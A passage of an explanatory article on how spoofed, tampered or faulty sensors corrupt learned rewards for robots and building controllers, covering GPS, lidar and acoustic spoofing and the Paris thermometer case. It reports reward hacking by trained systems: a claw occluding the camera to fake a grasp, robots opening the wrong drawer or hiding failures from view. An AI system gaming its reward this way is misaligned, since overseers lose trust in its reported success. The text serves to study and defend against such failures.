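# Sensor spoofing and tampering as a way to corrupt learned rewards, and the defences against it

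## What is a reward computed from sensors, and where can it be corrupted?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards actions that led to higher rewards. In a video game, the game software can supply an exact score. A robot, vehicle or heating system has no built-in score, so its designers often compute the reward from sensor readings. The reward might depend on whether a camera shows a drawer open, a satellite receiver places a vehicle at its destination, or a meter shows low power consumption. Anyone who can falsify those readings can change what the system learns without touching its code, and a broken sensor can have the same effect.

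Tampering means any deliberate interference that makes readings false, whether at the scene, in the device or in the data. Spoofing is tampering that gives a working sensor a counterfeit input. A false reading that nobody intended is a fault. The defences are detectors that flag unusual readings, cryptographic proof of where data came from, extra sensors, and learning methods that tolerate some false rewards. Researchers developed them in separate fields, several of which did not deal with learned rewards.

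### A robot that learns to open a drawer

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) instructed a small robot arm to pull out the drawer of a wooden box. The arm's starting policy (the rule that turns observations into actions, here a neural network) opened the drawer in 10% of trials. The arm then practised for 6,000 steps, in episodes of at most 70 steps. After each episode, a reward model (a learned program that turns observations into a score) took in the video and the instruction and returned a score from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met).

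After this training, the arm opened the drawer in 80% of 20 trials. When a person scored the episodes instead, it succeeded in 90%, a difference of two trials. It succeeded in only 45% when the scores came from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for reasoning about physical scenes. In one recording, that model gave 5 out of 5 even though the gripper had missed the handle and the drawer had stayed shut. A high score for a failed attempt is a false success, and this one occurred without any tampering.

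Training looks for the policy with the largest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The drawer affects learning only through these rewards, which depend on what the camera delivered.

### The sensor chain

A chain of physical and digital steps connects the drawer to the number 5, and false data can enter at each step. The first is the scene itself. Someone who moves an object, changes the lighting or hangs a picture in front of the lens alters the score even though every device works correctly. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π\*s*, included the environment among the points where an attacker can reach a reinforcement learner. They had earlier changed the path of a self-driving vehicle by rearranging obstacles on the road.

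The next stage is the sensing element, which turns light into an electrical signal. Behzadan and Munir give the example of lasers that blind a vehicle's cameras. Faults can also corrupt the signal at this stage. *Building an Affordable Self-Driving Lab* (2026) describes a bench-top apparatus that adjusts its lamps using readings from a light sensor, and names stray room light and the thermal drift of the lamps as possible limits on reproducibility. The apparatus does not use reinforcement learning, but a reward computed from the same readings would contain the same errors.

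The electronics behind the sensing element amplify the signal and turn it into numbers. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) imagine a household robot that stands in the shower, short-circuits its reward sensor and so receives the maximum reward.

A link then carries the numbers to the computer that runs the reward model. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) describes an attacker who intercepts data on such a link and delays, obscures or changes it. The link may be a short cable or a network that joins many machines. In *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 robots sent whole episodes to one central learner.

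The chain ends in stored data. Many learning algorithms keep past episodes in a memory and train on random samples from it, so a single altered entry can be used in training many times. Behzadan and Munir treat this memory as a separate target that an intruder could reach during or between training sessions.

The effect of one false image depends on what the reward model takes as input. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts such models by their input. Some score a single image, so one false frame is enough to corrupt the reward. Others take a sequence of images, or compare the scene before and after an action. In a comparison, a false image of either scene can corrupt the reward. For example, if a drawer is already open but the "before" image shows it closed, a robot that does nothing gets credit for opening it.

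### Three moments at which a false reading can arrive

A reward can first be corrupted when the reward model is trained. Lee and colleagues trained theirs on 45,072 scored episodes. Most public recordings of robots show successes, so they created failures by pairing a video with an instruction it did not fulfil or cutting the video off before the task was done. An automatic check then discarded examples whose score did not fit. People verified every example in the test set, but not in the training set. A false recording or score in the training data would affect the reward model and every robot that later used it, and an attacker could add one without going near a robot.

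Later, the finished reward model scores a policy in training, as in the drawer experiment. False readings at this stage change the scores of particular episodes, and the policy shifts in response. In the experiments that *Robometer* (2026) reports, the reward model's output also determines when an episode ends, so a false success both rewards the robot and ends the attempt before later images can contradict it.

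The last moment comes when a deployed system keeps learning. In *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a robot practised eight tabletop tasks, such as opening a drawer. In one six-hour run, it completed 456 episodes without any reward labels from a person. A vision-language model (a model that takes both images and text) compared pictures from before and after each attempt and returned 1 for success or 0 for failure. This number served as the reward and was also added to a record of the last 20 outcomes for that task. The system gave each task a practice weight of 1 − p, where p was its recent success rate, with a small minimum, so that the robot got more practice at tasks it failed more often.

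A run of false successes from a tampered camera at the drawer would therefore reinforce the wrong movement and reduce the practice that might have corrected it. Meanwhile, the system's own running success rate would rise. Fang and colleagues had people assess separate test runs at intervals, and with untampered cameras the two measures agreed closely at the end (71.9% by human judgement, 70.4% by the model's).

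### True reward, corruption function, observed reward

Everitt and colleagues gave the problem its standard mathematical form. They start from the usual description of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. They then split the reward in two. The true reward is what the designers want scored. The observed reward is the number the learner receives. A corruption function C connects them:

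observed reward in state s = C(s, true reward in state s)

All rewards lie between 0 and 1. Where nothing is wrong, C returns the true reward unchanged. In the shower, C returns 1 whatever the true reward is. For the drawer robot, a state would have to include anything that affects the camera. If a photograph of an open drawer hangs in front of the lens while the real drawer is shut, the true reward is 0 and C turns it into 1. Everitt and colleagues call this setup a corrupt reward Markov decision process. They measure a learner by its regret, which is the true reward the best possible policy would have collected minus the true reward the learner collected. A learner can therefore receive the maximum observed reward and still have a very large regret. They prove that no learner can be sure of doing well without some assumption about C.

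In this definition, C depends only on the state and the true reward, so it covers an attacker who switches the interference on and off at will only if the state also records what the attacker is doing. C also does not distinguish a false sensor reading from a genuine one that is misjudged. When Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a closed drawer, the model misread genuine images, so a more secure camera would not have helped.

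Tampering differs from the random noise in rewards that most reinforcement learning methods already cope with. Suppose success counts 1 and failure 0, and the reward model gets one episode in ten wrong at random. A policy that opens the drawer 80% of the time then has an average observed reward of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, while one that opens it 10% of the time has 0.18, so the better policy still looks better. The random error in these averages shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, to at most about 0.05 after a hundred and 0.005 after ten thousand, so this kind of noise slows learning but can be averaged out.

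Suppose instead that a reflection makes the drawer look open whenever the gripper rests at one spot. A policy that always goes to that spot has a true reward of 0 but an observed reward of 1, which is higher than 0.74. More episodes only make the learner's estimate of the wrong quantity more precise. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the observed reward is no longer an unbiased estimate of the true one.

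However, a systematic error is harmful only if it favours some behaviours over others. If the reward model added half a point to every episode's final score, the ranking of policies would stay the same. Harmful errors may also be large. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming a fixed limit on the gap between true and observed reward, but rejected the idea because all their examples exceed such a limit. A corrupt state may have a high observed reward and a true reward at or near zero.

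### Corrupting the reward and corrupting what the policy sees

A system can use a sensor reading to compute the reward, as an input to the policy, or for both. Behzadan and Munir illustrate the first use with a self-driving vehicle whose reward depends on its distance to a destination, as measured by GPS. If someone spoofs the GPS signals, the vehicle receives wrong rewards and may learn to navigate incorrectly. Huang and Zhu give the same example with a drone. Neither pair ran the experiment, but the example is useful for seeing how the effects of spoofing depend on where the system uses the reading.

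If the vehicle steers by camera and the receiver supplies only the reward, spoofing the receiver changes what the vehicle learns but not its view of the road. If the receiver instead guides the steering and an inspector at the destination gives the reward, a false position sends the vehicle off course, but the reward stays accurate, and training may even teach the policy to rely less on the receiver. In many designs, one receiver would both guide the steering and supply the reward. A single false position can then indicate to the policy that the vehicle has arrived and also trigger the reward for arriving, so the two errors are consistent. Once training has stopped and the policy is fixed, spoofing affects only the steering.

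Researchers have studied false observations more than false rewards. Most entries in Behzadan and Munir's 2018 survey of attacks concern false observations given to a trained policy. The survey lists only one work, about a system that defends a computer network, under manipulation of the reward. Huang and Zhu later analysed false rewards mathematically (as costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed), but in their model the learner still observes the true state. This is no longer the case when a spoofed receiver supplies both the observation and the reward, so such results do not automatically apply.

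### An outsider, a fault, or the learner's own behaviour

Huang and Zhu study deliberate falsification, and contrast this with the work of Everitt and colleagues, who look at unintended errors. Faults occur regardless of their effect on learning, and past failure rates give some indication of how often to expect them. An attacker can choose the timing, size and direction of the error, and can change methods once a defence is in place.

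The learner can also cause a misleading reading by itself, as it did in two cases where the cameras worked properly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells a well-known case from 2017, in which a person judged from one camera view whether a robot claw was holding an object. Training produced a policy that placed the claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a learned reward model. Training a robot to open the middle drawer raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but also raised the rate at which it opened a different drawer instead by 10.9 points.

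Behaviour of this sort has a large literature of its own. It belongs to the subject of tampering and faults where training amplifies a false reading that somebody or something else created. Luo and colleagues explain the amplification with a known formula for training that keeps the new policy close to the old one. The new share of each outcome is proportional to

old share × exp(score / λ)

where a smaller λ lets training move the policy further. Take a policy that opens the drawer in 10% of episodes, and suppose that in another 1% it happens to rest the gripper where the reflection makes the drawer look open. Both outcomes score 1, the remaining 89% score 0, and λ is 0.2. After training, real successes make up about 86% of episodes and false ones about 9%. The fault has not changed at all, yet its effect is almost nine times as frequent, and someone who watched only the success rate would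 be pleased. The robot in the shower is the extreme version of this, a fault that the learner comes across once and then returns to.

### Where rewards come from sensors in 2026

Rewards computed from sensors are used mainly in robot learning, and the practice is older than today's reward models. *Physical AI* (2026) describes how seven robot arms made over 580,000 grasp attempts in roughly 800 robot-hours, while software judged each attempt by comparing images of the bin before and after. More recently, programs have also written the scoring rule. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents a few minutes of recorded successes and failures and had them construct the reward. The reward for inserting a pin combined camera images with the gripper's height and an estimate of force. The reward for threading a zip tie used two camera views to prevent false successes.

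Rewards in large robot fleets can still come from people rather than cameras. The 96 robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) learned from their own executions during deployment, but human operators labelled each episode as a success or a failure. Wang and colleagues also used a success-or-failure label at the end of each episode, without a learned reward model. An attacker who fooled only the robots' cameras could still mislead the policies in such a system, but would find it harder to corrupt the reward.

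Outside robotics, the clearest examples of rewards computed from sensors are in buildings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live trials in the cooling systems of two commercial buildings. The reward was the negative of the energy that the chiller plant consumed over five minutes, so a meter that read too low would have raised it. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues controlled a heat pump in an occupied house for a month, using measured indoor temperature and electric power and a partly learned reward function. The controller saved an estimated 20.9% of heating energy, with a wide margin of error. The occupants complained of discomfort three times, which provided information about the house that did not come from the thermometer.

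In most building projects, the reward is less exposed to sensor tampering during training than these trials suggest. Exploration in an occupied building is costly, and according to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), developers usually train the controller in a simulator before installing it. Real sensors can then corrupt the reward only if the controller keeps learning after installation or if false measurements went into the simulator.

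## How can an outsider or a fault make a sensor report something false?

Most ways of falsifying a sensor reading require no access to the computer that uses it. An outsider can change what the sensor measures, send it a counterfeit signal, or disturb its electronics from a distance. Altering the data after it leaves the sensor requires access to the connection that carries it. Faults can produce many of the same false readings without an attacker.

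### Changing the scene

If someone warms the air around a thermometer, the thermometer still works as intended. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) calls this source manipulation, in which sensors accurately measure conditions that somebody has deliberately changed. In its example, a set of sensors estimates how much carbon a soil holds, and drying the site shifts all their readings. If the readings shift by the same amount, the data look exactly like data from a soil with more carbon. Sensors of different types may respond by different amounts, and that pattern can reveal the manipulation.

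Small changes to a scene can make a neural network misread a camera image. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. An image classifier then mistook it for a different sign that the researchers had chosen, in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The stickers were difficult to design because they had to work from different distances and angles, and the team had full knowledge of the network it was attacking. Placing a photograph in front of the lens requires no such knowledge, but anyone who walks past can see it.

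### The Paris airport thermometer, April 2026

Météo-France, the French weather service, runs a station at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris. Pilots and air traffic controllers rely on its readings. In the spring of 2026, Polymarket, an online platform where people bet on future events, also used them to settle bets on each day's highest temperature in Paris. Mealha's *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* reports that the readings for those bets came from a single sensor near the airport perimeter.

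The temperature reading jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April and by 5°C on the evening of 15 April. According to station data described in Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the reading on 15 April reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and fell to 16.9°C, then rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Humidity dropped abruptly at about the same time. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) cites an analysis by the data firm Bubblemaps, which found that no other station in the area had recorded the spike. One trader had bet $119 that the day's high would exceed 18°C, made a profit of $21,398 and later deleted the account.

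Météo-France's technicians examined the data and inspected the station, and the agency then complained to the airport police. In a statement to DL News, the agency mentioned "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" but no tool. The headlines about a hairdryer stem from speculation on internet forums. The title of Travel Extra's *Meteo-France says hairdryer was used to alter temperature readings at Paris CDG* attributes the claim to the agency, but Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that the exact cause was unconfirmed. The humidity reading gives some support to a heat source. Warming air by 5°C without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter, whereas altering only the temperature data would not have changed the humidity reading.

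The press accounts disagree on several details, most of which can be reconciled:

- **The second date.** Mealha gives 19 April, while the other accounts that date both jumps, and the station data, have 15 April. On 19 April Polymarket switched its Paris bets to the station at Le Bourget airport, so Mealha probably confused the two events.
- **The winnings.** Mealha has one user making almost €30,000 on 6 April. Kennedy and colleagues report wins of $14,000 on the first day and $20,000 on the second. These add up to the $34,000, or €29,069, that Travel Extra gives for both days together, so the €30,000 looks like the total. The $20,000 is NPR's $21,398, rounded down.
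- **The peak on 6 April.** Kennedy and colleagues give 22°C for both days. Travel Extra has 21°C on one date and 22°C on the other. The reading of 21.9°C on 15 April accounts for one of the 22s, but the figure for 6 April remains uncertain.

According to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from the French gambling regulator ANJ, the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and gave it to the national police office for cybercrime. On 16 July the regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket's website, on the ground that it advertised illegal gambling. Polymarket (2026) replied that it was talking to the cybercrime unit and would contest the block. By 23 August the company had gone to court, according to 24matins' *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer* (2026), which still describes the manipulation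 as alleged and mentions no arrest.

The tampering was easy because the bets depended on the day's highest temperature reading, so a few minutes of heat decided the result for the whole day. If the bets had depended on the day's average temperature, 5 extra degrees for 12 minutes would have raised it by about 0.04°C.

This point can also be tested on another Polymarket contract, which pays out according to whether Bitcoin's price rises over five minutes. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found that after the contract launched, large Bitcoin orders began arriving in the last ten seconds before each close. They classed the tenth of cycles with the most extreme late trading as manipulated. In those cycles, a side with a 90–100% chance of winning lost 34% of the time when the late orders ran against it, compared with 1% in normal cycles. In August 2026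 Polymarket began settling on an average price, and soon the average covered the last 60 seconds, so a ten-second push counted for only a sixth as much. The 921 accounts identified as manipulators had made $7.4 million on manipulated cycles in the 79 days before the change, but made $8,000 in the 79 days after it. The researchers had selected these accounts by their profits, so some decline was expected anyway, but the unusual trading before each close also largely disappeared.

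A brief disturbance can also trigger a false reward for a robot if a single high-scoring image ends the episode and counts as success. Averaging the score over several images would force the attacker to sustain the disturbance for longer, but would not help against a photograph that stays in front of the lens.

The false reading in Paris caused a betting contract to pay out but did not train anything, so the case is evidence about sensors and incentives, not about learned rewards. It does show that a working public instrument, run by a national agency, could deliver a false value that software and people then acted on. Polymarket later changed stations but, as Mealha reports, neither cancelled the settled contracts nor refunded the bets, so correcting the source did not undo the consequences. Repairing a camera likewise does not remove what a policy has already learned from false rewards.

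Tampering with a learned reward differs from the Paris case in two ways. The trader in Paris needed one false reading on one evening and received money for it directly. Someone who wants to change a robot's behaviour usually has to influence many episodes, and gains only if the changed behaviour benefits them. However, the Paris readings had an unusually attentive audience. Traders, weather enthusiasts and a meteorologist whose firm certifies insurance policies linked to the station all noticed the jumps, while a robot practising overnight in a warehouse has no such people watching its camera.

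### Counterfeit signals

Some sensors receive a signal of a known form, which an outsider can imitate. A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals from several satellites. These signals are extremely faint when they reach the ground, so a low-power transmitter nearby can overpower them with imitations.

In *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, Bhatti and Humphreys (2017) describe taking control of a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean this way, with the owner's consent. The false signals made the ship appear to be drifting off course, and when the crew corrected the apparent error, they steered onto a course the researchers had chosen. An attacker must overpower the real signals, but it is harder to take over without a sudden jump in position or time and to keep the false track consistent with the compass, speed log and other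 instruments on board. Bhatti and Humphreys managed this by making the deviation resemble the effect of a slowly changing ocean current.

Spoofing of this kind is now common outside experiments. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, reported in early 2025 that spoofing incidents rose 500% from 2023 to 2024. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight operators, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 by August. Six countries around the Baltic told the UN's civil aviation organisation that interference had affected nearly 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025. At sea, the ship-tracking company Windward counted about 970 affected ships a day in and around the Persian Gulf during the Israel-Iran fighting in June 2025.

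The Baltic and Gulf figures include jamming, which drowns the satellite signals in noise and leaves the receiver without a position. For a reward, the distinction is important. A vehicle with a jammed receiver gets no reading, which its software can recognise, while a spoofed one may get the reward for arriving at a place it never reached. That would require the false position to match the destination, however. Much of the spoofing in conflict zones is aimed at drones and missiles and gives every receiver in range the same false location. To a delivery robot that happens to be nearby, it is effectively a fault: large and systematic, but with no connection to what the robot is learning. (Europe's Galileo satellites now sign their navigation data cryptographically, which makes some kinds of counterfeit harder.)

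Lidar can be deceived in a similar way. It sends out laser pulses and calculates distances from the time their reflections take to return, so a pulse from another source that arrives at the right moment registers as a surface where there is none. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, first measured which false points they could create in a real lidar. When they added such points to recorded sensor data, the driving software they tested detected an obstacle directly ahead of the car in around 75% of attempts. The attacker needs precise timing, because an error of one nanosecond moves a false point by 15 centimetres, and must keep the beam on a small sensor that may be moving.

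### Effects the sensor was not built to measure

Sensors also respond to things their designers never meant them to measure. Many phones, drones and fitness trackers contain an accelerometer, a chip in which a microscopic mass on springs shifts when the device speeds up or slows down. Sound at the right pitch can shake this mass while the device lies still, and the electronics that sample the vibration may then record it as steady movement.

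*WALNUT* (Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, 2017) tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. Sound could push the output of 75% of the models away from the true value, and the researchers could control the output of 65% of the models. With a $5 speaker, they made a fitness tracker count steps that nobody had taken. A system that used the step count as a reward, as a stand-in for walking, would have rewarded the false steps.

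Microphones respond to light as well as to sound. Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues (2020), in *Light Commands*, varied the brightness of a laser beam in the pattern of a spoken command, and voice assistants carried out the command from up to 110 metres away. Radio waves can enter a sensor's circuit through wiring that acts as an aerial. Tu, Rampazzi and colleagues (2019), in *Trick or Heat?*, used them to raise and lower the readings of temperature sensors, including thermocouples, in equipment such as infant incubators. The amplifier behind the sensor converted the rapidly alternating interference into a constant offset, which the controller could not distinguish from a real change in temperature. Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2022), in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, used radio waves to insert patterns into camera images, which disrupted a barcode scanner.

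These attacks depend heavily on the device. A method that works on one model of accelerometer may fail on another, and distance, casing and shielding all weaken the effect. The attacks also suit some rewards better than others. If the reward is a single number, such as a temperature or a power reading, the attacker may need only a constant offset in the right direction. It would be far harder to use radio interference to produce a convincing picture of an open drawer than to spoil the picture.

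### Altering data on the link

Once a reading has become data, an attacker can falsify it without physically manipulating the sensor. Tyre-pressure sensors in cars, for example, send their readings to the dashboard by radio. In *Security and Privacy Vulnerabilities of In-Car Wireless Networks* (2010), Rouf, Miller and colleagues picked up these messages from about 40 metres away. The messages carried no proof of origin, and the cars did not check whether the values were plausible. The team sent false messages from a second vehicle and set off the pressure warning in a moving car whose tyres were fine.

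The main obstacle to altering readings in transit is access. The attacker has to reach the cable, network or radio channel, learn the message format, and get past any encryption, but can then send any values. For example, an attacker on the link between a power meter and a learning controller could report 3% less consumption whenever the controller took one particular action. Heat, sound or radio interference at the meter would rarely allow such fine control. The attacker could also resend old readings, which look normal because the meter really produced them.

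### Faults that produce the same readings

Some common types of fault harm a learned reward more than others because they favour certain behaviours more strongly.

Drift is a slow change in a sensor's output while the measured quantity stays the same. Suppose a power meter reads 1% lower each month. After a year, a cooling system that uses as much power as before appears to use about 11% less. Drift may have little effect on the learner, because it barely changes comparisons between actions taken minutes apart. But it misleads people who compare the first month with the last, and a learner that keeps old and new experience in the same memory.

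Saturation occurs when the measured quantity goes beyond the sensor's range. A force sensor that can read only up to 20 newtons gives the same value for a push of 20 newtons and one of 200. If the reward penalizes force, the learner has no reason to prefer the gentler push. A stuck sensor repeats one value whatever happens, so all actions earn the same reward from it. Learning from that sensor stops, which wastes time but does not in itself teach anything wrong.

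A displaced camera can be worse. Turning a camera by one degree shifts its view of an object one metre away by about 17 millimetres. If this happens between the "before" and "after" pictures, a reward model that compares them may mistake the shift for the drawer moving. A passer-by who knocks the camera causes an occasional random error. But if the robot's own arm knocks the mount during one kind of movement, the error occurs every time the robot makes that movement, and training can reinforce the movement.

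Turkish Airlines flight 1951 crashed on 25 February 2009 after its automatic throttle acted on a false reading from one faulty sensor. According to the Dutch Safety Board's 2010 report, the Boeing 737 was approaching Amsterdam at about 1,950 feet when its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, suddenly showed −8 feet. The right altimeter was working correctly, but the automatic throttle used the left one and reduced the engines to idle, as it should just above a runway. The crew noticed the loss of speed too late, and the aircraft stalled and hit a field short of the runway, killing nine of the 135 people on board. The Board also criticised the crew for not breaking off the approach.

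The throttle followed fixed rules, not learned ones. But like a false GPS position that places a vehicle at its destination, the false height indicated to the automation that the task was nearly complete. The flight recorder showed that the same fault had occurred on two of the aircraft's previous eight landings, both of which ended safely.

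## What does a learned reward model do when its view is wrong?

How a reward model that scores camera images reacts to a blocked, distorted or counterfeit view depends on what it learned from its training videos. Researchers can only find out by testing it, whereas an engineer could work out in advance how the automatic throttle on flight 1951 would react to a false height.

### From video frames to a score

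*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods of scoring what a robot does. All of them use a large model already trained on images, usually with text. This model usually turns video frames and a written instruction into lists of numbers, and a final stage turns these into a score.

Reward models differ in what their scores measure. RoboReward, which scored the drawer experiment of Lee and colleagues, returns one grade for the whole episode. Robometer takes eight frames and estimates progress and the probability of success at each. Robo-Dopamine compares an earlier picture with a later one and returns a number between −1 and 1 for how far the task moved back or forward. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes out what has changed since the last step and then gives a progress figure.

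Many developers label their training videos by time, so that a frame halfway through a successful demonstration counts as 50% complete. These labels take almost no effort to produce, but a model can match them by tracking how long the robot has been moving instead of what it has achieved. A common test of reward models has the same weakness. It measures how closely the score rises with elapsed time on successful videos, so a dummy evaluator that uses only elapsed time gets a perfect result. On executions that included a setback or ended unfinished, Liang and colleagues found that the scores of 17 of 27 evaluators mostly tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. Such a score could keep rising even when the camera provides no useful information.

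### When the camera cannot see the result

Liang and colleagues built a benchmark from 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Annotators marked when the robot completed or undid each part of a task. They also recorded whether the camera's view was good enough to judge the task. The view was sufficient in 715 videos, partial in 374, and insufficient in 28. The 27 evaluators had to judge, second by second, whether the task had moved forward or back.

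The main measure was Macro-F1, which averages an evaluator's accuracy at detecting forward and backward steps. About 90% of the changes were forward steps, so always answering "forward" scores 0.474. Nine of the 18 specialised single-camera evaluators scored lower.

For 347 of the videos with a poor view, another camera had recorded the same execution well. Of the 26 evaluators that could work from a single camera, 24 were less accurate with the poor view. Accuracy fell by at least 0.04 for 15 evaluators, and the largest drop was 0.129.

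These accuracy figures do not distinguish rewards that were too high from rewards that were too low. In one example, the reward was mostly too low. A robot put a bottle opener in a drawer and closed it, but its wrist camera faced the front of the drawer and missed the placement. Claude Opus 5.5 rated the task 100% complete from the front camera and 4% complete from the wrist camera, although one Robo-Dopamine model gave the wrist view the higher score. Missing a success withholds reward from correct behaviour, which slows learning.

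None of the evaluators had a way to report that the evidence was missing. In 22 videos, the view showed nothing of the task. When seven general-purpose vision-language models compared pairs of frames from these videos, six of them reported progress on 55–99% of the steps. When the models received the whole sequence at once, their scores stayed almost constant. Part of the difference arises because the prompt for pairs allowed only +1 or −1. However, three specialised models that could have left their scores unchanged also reported progress on 60–66% of the steps. All the videos came from working cameras, so the benchmark does not test a covered lens or a replayed recording.

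Extra cameras helped SOLE-R1 and four versions of Robo-Dopamine, which accept each camera's images separately. Their Macro-F1 rose by 0.048 to 0.101 on executions with three cameras. All five did better with a poor main view and two extra cameras than with one good view alone. Robo-Dopamine expects three views and received the same image three times in the single-camera test, which may exaggerate its gain. Flora-Rewarder, which received the views as tiles in one picture, gained nothing.

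Changing which camera was the main one also changed the answers of all seven multi-camera evaluators more often than rerunning them did. Falsifying the main camera's images might therefore do more damage than falsifying a secondary camera's. But every camera in this test worked correctly, and compensating for a camera that can't see what it needs to is a different problem from overriding one that sends false images.

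### Hidden objects and false successes

A poor view can also produce false successes. Schroeder and colleagues trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks with a reward model's output as the only reward. They reviewed 100 attempts by hand and sorted the failures by main cause. The reward model had reported a success that the images contradicted in 42% of the failures with GPT-5, 38% with Gemini 3 Pro, 35% with Gemini Robotics-ER and 9% with SOLE-R1. For example, models treated a hidden object as lifted, or a gripper near an object as grasping it.

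People made the same mistake in a 2017 OpenAI experiment, rewarding a robot claw that only appeared to hold its object. OpenAI describes a simple remedy, adding thick white lines to the image so that people could judge depth.

SOLE-R1 more often made the opposite error. In 34% of its failures it missed a brief event, such as a first contact, and in 29% it was unsure about the state of a partly hidden object and tended to give a low score. The training data probably explain much of this caution, because they included failed attempts, which Schroeder and colleagues made by inserting random movements into simulated demonstrations. When they left these attempts out, robots more often learned to exploit the reward, sometimes by hiding the failure from view.

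The review is small, and its judges were comparing their own model with general-purpose models from 2025. Newer models did better on 34 failed executions in the benchmark of Liang and colleagues. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 6% of the failures as highly as a typical success, and Robometer scored 9% that highly, but VLAC-8B, another specialised model, did so for 72%. However, the test used recorded videos, and training against a reward model can make a rare error common.

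A reward model's accuracy can also vary widely between settings. On the five-point scale of Lee and colleagues, GPT-5's average error was 0.28 points on one laboratory's recordings and 1.37 on another's, and Gemini 3 Pro's ranged from 0.37 to 1.49. A team that moves a well-tested reward model to a new robot or camera position may therefore get much worse rewards without any tampering.

### Glare, a green tint and a tilted camera

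*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that kept working when researchers distorted its images. The model needs one recording of a successful execution. It compares the robot's last five frames with every short clip of the recording and finds the best match. The robot earns a reward only if that match is strong enough and lies further along the recording than any previous match.

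Yang and colleagues tested four edits to a video of a robot folding a shirt. They added white glare, tinted the picture green, covered part of it with a black box, and warped the perspective as if someone had tilted the camera. In all four cases, the model's estimate of progress stayed close to a straight line from start to finish. They show this in a graph without error figures and concede that larger changes of viewpoint may reduce the model's accuracy.

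The test used only one edited video, which showed a success. It therefore indicates that RARM can still reward real progress when an image is bad, but it does not examine whether a bad image can make a failure look like progress. A separate comparison, of just one failed and one successful attempt at folding, gives some idea of how RARM treats failures when the images are good. The failure earned half as much reward as the success, whereas with four other reward models it earned 82–97% as much. Without the requirement for a strong match, RARM would have given the failure almost twice the reward of the success.

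Requiring a strong match should help against a covered lens, since a black image is unlikely to resemble any part of the recording. It would not help against an attacker who fed the successful recording into the camera link, because that video would match perfectly throughout and produce the full reward.

### The wrong drawer

A reward model can also give a false success when the camera shows everything clearly. In Luo and colleagues' main experiment, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres, while the drawer above it was already partly open. A run counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further and did not complete the task.

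They trained the same starting policy several times, with 5,040 practice episodes per run. Five runs used Robometer's estimate of the probability of success as the reward, and five others used the simulator's record of whether the robot had completed the task. They tested each trained policy from 512 starting situations, and later ran some on a real Franka robot arm without further training. The table gives the percentage of attempts that ended in each outcome. The last row gives the results for a repair described below.

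| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Simulator's record | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | 31.3 | 16.0 | 18.3 | 10.8 |

Training with Robometer raised both success and wrong-object failures, whereas training on the simulator's record raised success and left wrong-object failures almost unchanged. Three runs with RoboReward gave a similar result to Robometer, with success rising by 5.9 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 11.6. On the real robot, which made 120 attempts with each set of trained policies, the wrong-object failure rate was 14.2 points higher with Robometer than with the simulator's record. The 95% interval runs from about 4 to 25 points,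 so the effect on hardware is fairly clear but its size is uncertain.

The usual accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. It asks how often a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Robometer reached .850 across all failures, but only .539 when the comparison was between successes and wrong-object failures. Wrong-object failures made up just 17% of all failures. The remaining 83% were mostly attempts that achieved little, and for Robometer to reach .850 overall, it must have scored about .91 on those:

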